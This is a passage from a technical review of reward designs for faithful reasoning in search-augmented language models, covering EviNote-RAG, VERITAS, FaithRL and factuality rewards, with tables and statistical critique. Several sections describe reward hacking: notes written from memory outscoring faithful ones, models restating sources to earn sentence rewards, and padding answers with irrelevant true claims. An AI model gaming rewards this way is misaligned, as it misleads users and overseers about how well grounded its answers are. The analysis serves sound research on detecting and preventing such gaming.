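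Dai and colleagues used GRPO with four answers per question. To see how training would treat the different kinds of note, suppose the policy gets the Jupiter question and its search returns one passage, which calls Jupiter a planet but doesn't compare its size with any other planet's.

| Last note | Answer | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "* Jupiter is a planet in the solar system. - Its size relative to the others is unclear." | Jupiter | 0.20 | 1.20 | +0.22 |
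| "* Jupiter is the largest planet. - Saturn may be close in size." | Saturn | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| "* Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system." | Jupiter | 0.95 | 1.95 | +1.29 |
| None | Saturn | None | 0 | −1.51 |

The mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.696. Only the cautious note in the first row is faithful to the passage. The note in the third row comes from memory and contains invented evidence, but its advantage is six times as large. This difference comes from the judge's score. With a reward for the answer alone, both notes would have had an advantage of +1, and training would have favored neither.

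Notes that are faithful to the passages can still score well. When the passages contain the answer, the model can easily copy it into the note, which earns the same reward as recalling it from memory. In each of Dai and colleagues' three published examples, the note draws on statements from the passages. One of these questions asks which film won the Oscar for Best Picture in 1976, and the reference answer is *Rocky*, which was released in 1976 and won at the 1977 ceremony. A note naming *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, the winner at the 1976 ceremony, could be just as faithful to the passages, but the judge would have to reject it because the reference answer is based on the year of release.

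Adding the passages to the comparison would require more than changing the formula. Three search results in AutoRefine total at least 600 tokens, and a judge as small as DistilBERT might give unreliable verdicts on premises that long. Two later systems, VERITAS and FaithRL, include rewards that compare reasoning with retrieved text.

### What the judge added to the notes

Dai and colleagues trained versions of the system with and without the judge and tested them on seven sets of questions. Six sets had 500 questions each, and the seventh, Bamboogle, had 125. The table shows F1, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, for three of the sets. The last column gives the number of right answers across all seven, calculated from the exact-match rates.

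| Training | 2Wiki, F1 | Bamboogle, F1 | PopQA, F1 | Right answers out of 3,125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.498 | 1,306 |
| Plain summaries | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 1,462 |
| Structured notes | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.524 | 1,503 |
| Structured notes and judge | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.491 | 1,532 |
| Forced summaries | 0.334 | 0.338 | 0.472 | 1,224 |
| Forced summaries and random reward | 0.410 | 0.328 | 0.514 | 1,377 |
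| Forced summaries and judge | 0.426 | 0.224 | 0.528 | 1,395 |

Most of the improvement over Search-R1 came from prompting the model to write a short summary before answering, which added 156 correct answers without any marks or judge. The structured notes added 41 more, and the judge another 29. Dai and colleagues highlight a 91% gain in F1 on 2Wiki, from 0.280 to 0.536, but the notes without the judge had already raised it to 0.505.

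The judge raised F1 by 3 points on 2Wiki, 9 on Bamboogle and 2 on Musique, three sets whose questions require facts from several articles. On PopQA, which asks for single facts, it lowered F1 by 3 points, to below Search-R1's score. On the other three sets, F1 changed by less than one point. Dai and colleagues conclude that the judge helps most when reasoning chains are long or evidence is noisy. This is plausible, since a note on such a question has more ways to omit a necessary step, and the model earns the reward for a correct answer less often.

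However, the test sets are small for differences of this size. The gain on Bamboogle is nine questions, from 44 right answers to 53. How likely chance is to produce such a gap depends on how many questions only one of the two models got right. If there were 39 such questions, split 24 to 15, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The loss on PopQA, 17 fewer right answers out of 500, could also be due to chance. Over all seven sets, the version trained with the judge got 29 more answers right, a gain of less than one percentage point. If each version got about 200 questions right that the other got wrong, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in six. Dai and colleagues also give only one result for each version, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

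Dai and colleagues measured answer accuracy and scored the notes with the same Evidence Quality Reward they had used in training. Neither measure compares the notes with the passages, and no human readers or held-out judge did so either. They describe the resulting reasoning as "faithful", but they didn't test whether it was faithful to the sources. Higher accuracy doesn't show that it was, because a model that learned to write down what it remembered would also answer more questions correctly.

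### The random-reward control

Adding a term to a reward can change training regardless of what the term measures. To test for this, Dai and colleagues replaced the judge with a random reward, which gave 0.1 to a wrong answer with a probability of one third. They ran the comparison on forced summaries, a version of the system in which the reward drops to zero whenever the summary is missing.

On Bamboogle, the random reward produced an F1 of 0.328 and 37 right answers, compared with 0.224 and 26 for the judge reward. Forced summaries with no extra reward also beat the judge reward, with an F1 of 0.338. On most of the other sets, the judge reward did slightly better than the random reward. Across all seven sets, the judge reward produced 171 more right answers than forced summaries alone, and the random reward produced 153 more. A reward with no information about the notes therefore produced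 about nine tenths of the judge's apparent benefit in this setting.

Some of the Musique figures may be copying errors. Search-R1, forced summaries, and forced summaries with the judge all have the same F1 and the same exact-match rate on Musique to three decimals, which is unlikely for three separately trained models. Leaving out Musique barely changes the comparison, with totals of 171 for the judge and 151 for the random reward.

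Dai and colleagues argue that forced summaries make rewards too sparse and that the random bonus relieves this. Under GRPO, even a small bonus has a large effect. If all four answers are wrong and one happens to receive 0.1, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The policy then gets a normal-sized update in a random direction instead of no update. It isn't obvious why this should improve accuracy.

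Similar results exist in mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse. The cause is still disputed. Proposed explanations include a side effect of GRPO's clipping rule that strengthens the model's existing habits, test problems in its earlier training data, and its general strength. EviNote-RAG also uses a model from the Qwen2.5 family and older public benchmarks, so a random-reward control is especially important for evaluating it.

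Dai and colleagues' random-reward control doesn't show how much the judge contributes to the complete system. They did not combine the random reward with structured notes, the setting where the judge gave its best results. The random bonus was also at most 0.1 and applied only to wrong answers, while the judge could add up to 1 to any well-formed answer. A closer control would shuffle the judge's scores among notes for different questions, so that the rewards kept their size and spread but no longer depended on each note's content.

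### Training stability

Dai and colleagues also argue that their design makes training more stable. Search-R1's training broke down after about 80 steps, when the policy suddenly moved far from the reference model and its reward collapsed. Its responses grew to more than 900 tokens. EviNote-RAG trained smoothly over the same period and gave shorter responses. When it was trained without the entailment judge, responses became extremely short around step 70 and the time per token rose, neither of which happened with the judge. This fits a reward that treats notes as premises, since a nearly empty note entails nothing.

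The overall stability seems to come mainly from the notes. Dai and colleagues rank the full system, structured notes without the judge, and plain summaries as about equally stable. Among the forced summaries, the random reward ranks as more stable than the judge, although elsewhere in the same appendix they credit the judge with steadier rewards. Their first finding is that stable training depends on good instructions and "not merely" on the reward.

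Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, investigated why training breaks down in systems like Search-R1. They found that the probability of correct responses stagnated and then fell while the reward was still rising. One cause is that correct and incorrect responses often begin alike. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of incorrect responses retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole response, so it penalizes these good searches along with the wrong answers that follow. The model becomes less confident in its searches, which makes later updates larger and less stable until training collapses.

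This suggests how the judge could help. If the search succeeded and the note recorded the right fact, a wrong final answer still earns up to 1.1, so GRPO penalizes the search less or not at all. In the Jupiter example, the response in the second row had an advantage of zero, but a reward for the answer alone would have given it −1. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation. Plain summaries earn no such partial credit and were just as stable, so this can't be the whole explanation.

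Training can also be stable without an entailment judge. Deng and colleagues kept the outcome reward and added a penalty that applies only when an update lowers the probability of a response's actions. Training no longer collapsed, and the 7-billion-parameter model performed 37% better than with ordinary GRPO on seven question-answering benchmarks. They also warn that rewards for intermediate steps require more resources and make reward hacking easier.

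### Two rewards without an entailment judge

AutoRefine, from May 2025, follows almost the same steps as EviNote-RAG but replaces the judge with a text match. After each search, the model condenses the passages into a short refinement. If the final answer shares any words with the reference, the reward is its F1 score. If it shares none, the reward is 0.1 when the refinements contain every word of the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. A completely wrong answer therefore can't outscore a right one. The match is cruder than entailment, because both of the Jupiter notes in Dai and colleagues' example would pass, as would "The largest planet is not Jupiter". This formula leaves out the passages too, so a remembered answer scores as well as one from the search.

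The text match nevertheless produced a larger gain than the entailment judge. In the 3-billion-parameter base model, it raised average exact-match accuracy on the same seven benchmarks from 37.6% to 40.5%, with no change on Bamboogle. In the instruction-tuned version, it raised the average from 36.0% to 39.6%. In EviNote-RAG, DistilBERT's scores had raised the corresponding average by 1.6 points. The models and test samples differ, so this doesn't show that text matching is the better reward, but entailment has yet to show an advantage over a much simpler test for the correct answer.

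Shi and colleagues also tracked how often the retrieved passages contained the correct answer and how often the refinements did, a comparison that is missing for EviNote-RAG. The two rates converged during training. If the model had often added answers from memory, the refinements would probably have contained the correct answer more often than the passages did. The convergence is only indirect evidence against this, because refinements that add an answer from memory can be offset by others that miss an answer in the passages.

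*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes EviOmni, a system that first reasons about the passages and then writes a short extract. During training, the model has to answer from the extract alone, with the passages and the reasoning removed from its input. The F1 score of that answer is part of the reward. The reward also depends on two other answers, one written without the extract and one with nothing removed, and on the length of each part and the format. For the Jupiter question, an extract that only calls Jupiter a planet would lower the reward if the model could no longer answer from it.

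This intervention tests whether the extract is enough to answer the question, without relying on a classifier. An extract written from memory can still pass, and so can a useless one if the model can answer without it. With no passages, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 25% of Natural Questions and 47% of TriviaQA questions exactly right. EviOmni's clearest benefit was compression. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, extracts about one thirty-eighth as long as the passages gave 41.1% exact matches on Natural Questions, compared with 42.0% for the full passages.

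Scoring the extract raised accuracy modestly. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the answer written from the full context, the small model averaged 38.6% across three benchmarks. Rewarding only the answer from the extract gave 39.1%, and rewarding all three answers gave 39.5%. They also changed GRPO so that the standard deviation it divides by can't fall below a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, two answers with rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 would get advantages of −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −1 and +1.

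## VERITAS and FaithRL: rewards for each step of a search or a chain of reasoning

In VERITAS, a judge reads the retrieved passages together with what the model writes next. EviNote-RAG's judge never saw the passages, so it could not tell whether a note was based on them or written from memory. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built VERITAS on Search-R1, whose model writes a thought, sends a search query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats these steps until it answers. FaithRL, from February 2026, scores every sentence of a model's reasoning against a source the model already has.

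### Three checks on a search

Xu and colleagues defined three kinds of faithfulness, which they call Think-Search, Information-Think and Think-Answer.

| Check | What it tests | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Query check (Think-Search) | The query follows from the thought before it | An NLI classifier and, separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Evidence check (Information-Think) | The next thought uses the retrieved passages | Claude Sonnet 4.5; during training, a smaller model that imitates Claude |
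| Answer check (Think-Answer) | The answer follows from the last thought | The same NLI classifier and, separately, a text match that looks for the answer in the thought |

The classifier is the 11-billion-parameter model that Roit and colleagues used to reward summaries. If thoughts count as notes, the evidence check tests whether the source supports the note, and the answer check tests whether the note supports the answer. Neither check tests whether the thought produced the answer.

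The evidence check is looser in practice than in its definition. Under the definition, a thought passes if it is a valid summary of the new passages or a valid deduction from them. The prompt's only test is whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". In one published example, the model had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. A retrieved passage identified him by stating that the banker Walter Sachs was born to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The model wrote that the results were mostly about Walter and contained nothing about a husband, repeated the same search, and eventually answered "partner", a position that Walter had held.

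Xu and colleagues count that thought as unfaithful, but a judge that took the prompt literally could accept it, because the model did consider the passage. The model could also report a passage correctly and then add something from memory. *SOAR* (2026) addresses such additions by having the model declare whether its evidence comes from the search or its own knowledge, and rewarding reasoning that matches the declaration.

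### Agents trained for right answers

Xu and colleagues first applied the checks to existing search agents, including ReSearch and DeSA, two systems similar to Search-R1. The table shows the results for five of these agents on Natural Questions (NQ).

| Agent | Right answers | Evidence check, by Claude | Answer check, by text match | Answer check, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 68.5% | 80.8% | 58.3% |
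| Search-R1 with format reward | 48.8% | 24.1% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| ReSearch-7B | 39.6% | 70.7% | 87.7% | 83.6% |
| DeSA-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 57.5% | 42.7% |
| DeSA-3B | 37.5% | 18.2% | 45.2% | 72.6% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, Search-R1 scored 0.564 on the evidence check, and the best agent, ReSearch-7B, scored 0.586. Accuracy did not reliably predict these scores. DeSA-7B answered almost as many NQ questions correctly as Search-R1 but passed the evidence check about a third as often.

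The format reward in the second row, which gives partial credit for using the prescribed tags, comes from *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). With PPO, it raised a 3-billion-parameter base model's average accuracy from 30.3% to 38.9%, but it made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model in the table. Xu and colleagues read the larger model's output and found that it often went straight from the passages to another query without discussing them, and tended to search until it ran out of turns. In one case, its reasoning ended with the need to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and it then correctly answered Wilhelm Röntgen.

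A low score on the evidence check doesn't prove that a model ignored the passages, because the check covers only what the model wrote about them. This model almost certainly used passages that its thoughts never mentioned, since it averaged 43.4% right answers on seven benchmarks, compared with 27.6% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, measure the use of evidence without a judge. They calculate how probable the model's next thought and query are with the latest passages visible, and again with those passages hidden from the model's attention. The reward is the difference per token:

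$$s = \frac{1}{m}\left[\log \pi(a \mid h, E) - \log \pi(a \mid h, M(E))\right]$$

Here $a$ is the next thought and query, $m$ its length in tokens, $h$ everything before the passages, $E$ the passages and $M(E)$ the hidden passages. A thought that was just as likely without the evidence scores about zero, but a thought that misreads a passage can score high, because the passage influenced it without supporting it.

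### When two checks of one property disagree

The last two columns of the table both measure whether the answer follows from the last thought, but they rank the agents differently. Search-R1 does much better than DeSA-3B by text match but worse by the classifier.

For DeSA-3B, the two checks agree on only 46.4% of answers. The published rates imply that, out of 100 answers, both checks accept about 32 and both reject about 14. The classifier accepts about 41 that the text match rejects, and the remaining 13 or so pass only the text match.

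Some agreement would occur even if the checks had nothing in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each check gave its verdicts at its usual rate but independently of the other. The text match accepts 45.2% of DeSA-3B's answers and the classifier 72.6%. By chance, both would accept 0.452 × 0.726 = 32.8% and both would reject 0.548 × 0.274 = 15.0%, so $p_e$ is 47.8%. Kappa is then (0.464 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478), or −0.027. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a value near zero means that the verdict of one check gives almost no information about the verdict of the other.

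Two judges can also agree often and still have a low kappa. If each accepts a random 95% of queries, they agree 90.5% of the time. On Search-R1's queries for NQ, Claude and the classifier agreed 94.7% of the time, yet the published kappa is 0.058. Xu and colleagues attribute such low values to how few queries were rejected. But that agreement rate and the published acceptance rates, 93.5% and 95.1%, would give a kappa of about 0.51, so they may have averaged the rates and the agreement in different ways.

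Xu and colleagues read examples and found that the classifier often rejected sound answers because they were short phrases. EviNote-RAG avoids this problem by joining the answer to its question. Rejecting short answers would make the classifier stricter than the text match, but it was more lenient for DeSA-3B, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why. They chose the text match for training, although it misses paraphrases and, like the text match in AutoRefine, can accept a statement that denies the answer.

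### A smaller judge that imitates Claude

Calling Claude for every thought during training would have been too slow and expensive, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict Claude's verdicts on the evidence check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled 27,000 examples from Search-R1's searches, and they trained the reward model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on 24,000 of them. On the other 3,000, the reward model matched Claude 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.797. When asked again, Claude matched its own earlier labels only 92.0% of the time.

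One of the researchers also labeled 100 examples. The reward model, which imitates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with 91 of these labels, and Claude itself agreed with 85. The sample is too small to show that the reward model is better than Claude.

The reward model was less reliable on text from a model that wrote differently from the reward model's training examples. On NQ, it passed 33.9% of the thoughts from Search-R1 with the format reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 24.1%, and the two judges agreed on 73% of the thoughts. This is a concern because training a policy on the reward also changes how it writes.

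### What the rewards changed

The reward adds small bonuses to the usual score for an exact match (EM):

$$R = R_{\mathrm{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\mathrm{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\mathrm{answer}}$$

The query check has no weight because Search-R1 already did well on it. Xu and colleagues write that all the agents did well on it, although Claude accepted only 25.6% of DeSA-7B's queries on HotpotQA. The formula gives 0.07 to a wrong answer that passes both checks and 1 to a right answer that passes neither, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, although it could in EviNote-RAG. VERITAS trains with Proximal Policy Optimization, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't scale up small differences in reward between answers to the same question.

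The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Right answers | Evidence check | Query check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
| With evidence reward | 44.7% | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| With answer reward | 43.9% | 0.652 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| With both | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

Xu and colleagues report gains of 8.5 points on the evidence check (about 14% in relative terms) and 6.2 points on the answer check (7.7%). Accuracy rose by 1.4 points with both rewards. In three repeat runs with the evidence reward alone, accuracy was between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the improvement in accuracy is small but fairly stable.

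The evidence reward produced nearly all of the benefit. On its own, it raised the score on the answer check slightly more than the answer reward did. Adding the answer reward lowered accuracy a little. With both rewards, the answer-check score fell on TriviaQA and PopQA, barely changed on Bamboogle, and rose on the other datasets. Raising either reward's weight above 0.05 reduced accuracy.

The timing of the rewards also mattered. In the main version, the model is rewarded only for right answers during one full pass through the data, and the other rewards then grow to full weight over half a pass. Giving the evidence reward from the start raised the evidence score from 0.697 to 0.766 but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. Xu and colleagues describe this as hacking the faithfulness reward, and found the policy explored less. But 43.3% is no worse than Search-R1's accuracy, and the extra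 faithfulness might be genuine. Deciding between these explanations would require human readers or a different judge.

Xu and colleagues did not use an independent judge for these final results. The same reward model scored the thoughts in training and in the evaluation, and the text match scored the answers in both. They note that their held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from the model that labeled the training data, but they used it only in the earlier diagnosis of existing agents. The researcher's 100 labels covered the reward model's test examples, which came from Search-R1's searches, not from the models trained with VERITAS. The query check and accuracy were the only measures in the table not used as new rewards, and both barely changed.

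The gain is also close in size to the measurement error. The reward model had scored the format-reward model 10 points higher than Claude did. The reward model also passed 71.2% of Search-R1's thoughts on NQ in the diagnosis and 76.2% in the final comparison, apparently for the same trained model.

### FaithRL: a score for every sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, leave out the search. Their models receive a question and a context that contains the evidence, reason in writing, and answer. The models are small, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. (Another team used the name FaithRL in the same month for a different way of rewarding supported steps, described in *FaithRL* (2026).)

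The judge is HHEM-2.1, a checker from the company Vectara. Its premise is the context, and its hypothesis is one sentence of the reasoning. Apart from a penalty for repeated phrases, the reward for each sentence is

$$R_j = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{wrong answer} \\ -1 & \text{right answer, unsupported sentence} \\ \max(0,\ 1 - R_{\mathrm{inf}}) & \text{right answer, supported sentence} \end{cases}$$

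where $R_{\mathrm{inf}}$ is a penalty for sentences that add nothing new. Suppose the model reads the newsletter about the Harwick bridge and writes, "The bridge opened in June 1931. It has a steel frame. So the answer is 1931." An outcome reward would give all three sentences +1. FaithRL gives −1 to the second, even though the frame really is steel, because the newsletter doesn't mention it. If the model answers "1958" instead, every sentence gets −1, including the accurate first one.

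HHEM is imperfect. Nie and colleagues had students annotate 200 responses sentence by sentence, and against their labels HHEM had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%. It was still a better source of rewards than Qwen3-8B, a general model. The largest policy's answers had an average faithfulness of 91.5% when HHEM supplied the rewards and 83.4% when Qwen3-8B did.

### Restarting from the last supported sentence

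Penalizing a whole chain of reasoning for a wrong answer also penalizes the sound steps at its start. Deng and colleagues found that penalizing failed responses likewise penalizes the good searches in them. FaithRL reduces this problem by resampling. When HHEM finds an unsupported sentence, the program keeps the reasoning before that sentence and has the model write a new continuation. The model trains on both versions. If HHEM finds no unsupported sentence, the model writes a second response from scratch, so every question gets the same number of samples.

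The two versions share an opening, so it receives the average of their rewards. If the original continuation leads to a wrong answer (−1) and the new one to a right answer (+1), the opening's reward is zero. Training then discourages only the original continuation and encourages only the new one, without anyone having to score the opening.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the new version earned a higher reward than the original 83% of the time. But 61% of the new versions still contained unsupported statements, compared with 88% of the originals.

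The table gives averages over five question-answering benchmarks. Each cell shows the share of answers that the context supports, followed by accuracy (F1).

| Training | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| GRPO, answer only | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

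FaithRL's evaluation is more independent than that of VERITAS because Qwen3-32B, which judged whether the answers were supported, was not used to compute rewards in training. FaithRL raised the share of supported answers by only 2.5, 1.3 and 0.2 points over the best alternative method for each model. The reasoning improved more clearly. On NewsQA, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong.

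Most of the gain in answer support depended on resampling. Without it, the DeepSeek model's answer support was 67.2%, one point higher than before training. Its accuracy still rose to 54.3%. Nie and colleagues did not test resampling with an ordinary outcome reward, so it is unknown how much the sentence scores contribute to the full method.

### Restating the source to earn rewards

A context entails its own sentences, so a model can earn the sentence reward by paraphrasing what it has just read. Nie and colleagues observed this in training. One question asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier. The DeepSeek model repeatedly restated who had directed which film, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned dates for both directors but never compared them.

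The penalty $R_{\mathrm{inf}}$ targets this behavior. For each sentence, a small embedding model finds the most similar earlier one. The new sentence counts as a repeat if their similarity exceeds 0.9 and HHEM accepts the new sentence. The first repeat of a given sentence loses 0.2 of its reward, the second loses 0.4, and the fifth earns nothing. Removing the penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's answer support by 1.9 points and its accuracy by 1.2. Removing the separate penalty for repeated phrases had a larger effect, lowering support by 5.7 points and accuracy by 7.6.

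With these penalties and the reuse of openings, the models wrote much less during training. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 231 tokens per sample with FaithRL and 1,805 with GRPO. When Qwen3-32B evaluated the reasoning, its instructions included a separate label for remarks such as "Wait, I need to think", which make no factual claim. The training reward has only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, so it may have penalized such harmless remarks and led the models to drop some of them.

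### Outcome rewards can make reasoning less faithful

Nie and colleagues also tracked the DeepSeek model on NewsQA while it trained with GRPO and was rewarded only for right answers. The share of supported answers rose, but the share of responses with fully supported reasoning fell. They attribute this to the outcome reward, which reinforces every sentence in a response that reaches the right answer, including any unsupported steps.

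The measurement has limits. A response fails if even one sentence is unsupported, so longer reasoning fails more often even when its sentences are just as reliable. Only 6% of the untrained model's responses passed, which left little room for a decline. Nie and colleagues report the share of unsupported sentences for the untrained model and for FaithRL, but not for GRPO.

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) provides stronger evidence from medical questions. Its agent searches guidelines and research abstracts, then lists claims with citations and gives an answer. After supervised training, 16.5% of claims either had no citation or were not supported by the cited text, as judged by GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also nearly doubled the share of such claims, to 31.8%.

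Chen and colleagues then gave no credit for a right answer unless an NLI model accepted every claim against its own citations. The share fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. The agent's overlap with evidence that physicians had listed rose from 58.7 to 82.6, so it had not simply stopped making claims. This rule is much harsher than the one in VERITAS, where a right answer with unfaithful reasoning loses at most 0.07 out of 1.07.

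Even when a model answers correctly, a misreading in one of its steps can spoil its answer to another question. Nie and colleagues took correct responses that contained unsupported steps and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported statements. These questions led the DeepSeek model to unfaithful answers 59% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 49% of the time. The rates overstate the usual risk, since the researchers kept only the question in every five that caused the most errors.

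### Rewarding the search itself

In May 2025, Jin and colleagues tried to improve Search-R1 with a reward for successful retrieval. A response with a wrong answer earned an extra 0.1 if it used the prescribed format and the retrieved passages contained the correct answer as a string of text. They wanted to give the model some credit for a good query when it failed to use the results.

Average accuracy fell in three of the four settings Jin and colleagues tested. The largest drop was from 38.9% to 34.0%, for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, and the only gain was from 38.2% to 38.5%, for the same model trained with GRPO. Larger retrieval rewards made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already trains the model to search well, because a useful search makes a right answer more likely, and that rewarding text matches may steer the model away from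 search strategies it would otherwise have learned.

Unlike the reward in VERITAS, theirs depends on whether the passages contain the answer and not on how the model reasons about them, so it tests none of the four links between source, note and answer. It also goes only to wrong answers. With the settings for the 7-billion-parameter model, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.4, and successful retrieval raised this to 0.5, closer to the reward for a right answer. The evidence reward in VERITAS can also favor one right answer over another if the thoughts behind it make better use of the passages.

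The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test faithfulness. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly changed when they gave their evidence reward from the start of training. It improved only when they delayed the reward.

A more selective reward for evidence may work better than a text match. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), the agent extracts facts from the passages and stores them separately. The training method compares several attempts at the same question to estimate how useful each fact was, then rewards the steps that found useful ones. This improved evidence precision and retrieval quality. But the estimates depend only on which attempts succeeded, so a fact the agent copied wrongly can still earn credit if it tends to accompany right answers.

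## Rewarding true claims in long answers without rewarding brevity

A chatbot often writes a biography or explains a subject from memory, with no article or search results to be faithful to. An entailment judge can still score the answer if a search engine supplies the premise afterward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) used VeriScore, a judge of this kind, to reward true claims in long answers. In early experiments, rewarding only precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, led to much shorter answers, as an entailment reward had in summaries. When detail was rewarded too, the model could increase its reward by adding true statements that had little to do with the question.

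### From an answer to two counts

VeriScore (2024) was built to evaluate models. A language model lists the verifiable claims in an answer. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim, and a second language model decides whether the results support it. This gives the total number of claims $T$ and the number of supported claims $F$.

Each verdict is an entailment judgment with the search results as the premise, so VeriScore tests factuality only to the extent that those results are reliable. It would accept "The Harwick bridge has a steel frame" if a web page in the results described the steel frame, even though that claim is not in the newsletter. It would reject June 1931 as the opening date if the results gave the true year, 1932, but accept it if they only repeated the newsletter's misprint.

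The original program needs about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extractions, searches and verdicts in parallel, with copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 graphics processors.

### What each term of the reward prevents

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Any other answer gets

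$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{answer preferred to reference})$$

The first term discourages false claims, and the 1 in its denominator avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second discourages short answers. It grows with the number of supported claims, but the logarithm makes each additional claim add less. The third is meant to discourage answers that are true but irrelevant, and adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that training starts from, both writes the reference answer and compares the two.

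Suppose one answer has 9 of 10 claims supported and another has 20 of 25. Without the third term, their rewards depend on $\lambda$ as follows.

| Supported claims | Precision | Reward, $\lambda$ = 0 | Reward, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | Reward, $\lambda$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

The first answer has higher precision, so the second earns a higher reward only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.066. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1 for their main model, so its reward has no separate term for detail.

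However, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the first term also encourages detail. An answer whose only claim is supported earns 0.5, while an answer with ten supported claims out of ten earns 0.91. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value whenever the claim's chance of being supported exceeds $F/(T+1)$. For the answer with 9 of 10 claims supported, that threshold is 82%, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 lowers it to 73%.

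A claim that is almost certain to pass therefore raises the first term whether or not it answers the question. An answer with no claims gets zero from the first two terms. A model that knows nothing about a person earns at most $\mu$ if it admits this and stops, but it can earn nearly 1 if it goes on to list well-known facts about a related subject.

### Precision, detail and preference

Chen and colleagues used Llama 4 to write 7,000 training questions that call for factual answers. They first trained the policy on 3,000 of them with supervised fine-tuning, using the most accurate of ten answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to each. They used the rest for reinforcement learning, with four answers per question. Their variant of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in score stay small.

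The table gives averages over six benchmarks, which include biographies, everyday user questions and a set chosen for its difficulty. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answers over the untrained model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Supervised | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
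| RL, precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RL, precision and preference (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| RL, all three terms ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| RL, all three terms ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model's precision rose by 23 points, and the number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on the hardest benchmark but hardly changed on two others. DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were similar in length reached almost the same precision. The main advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO was that GPT-4o judged its answers to be much better.

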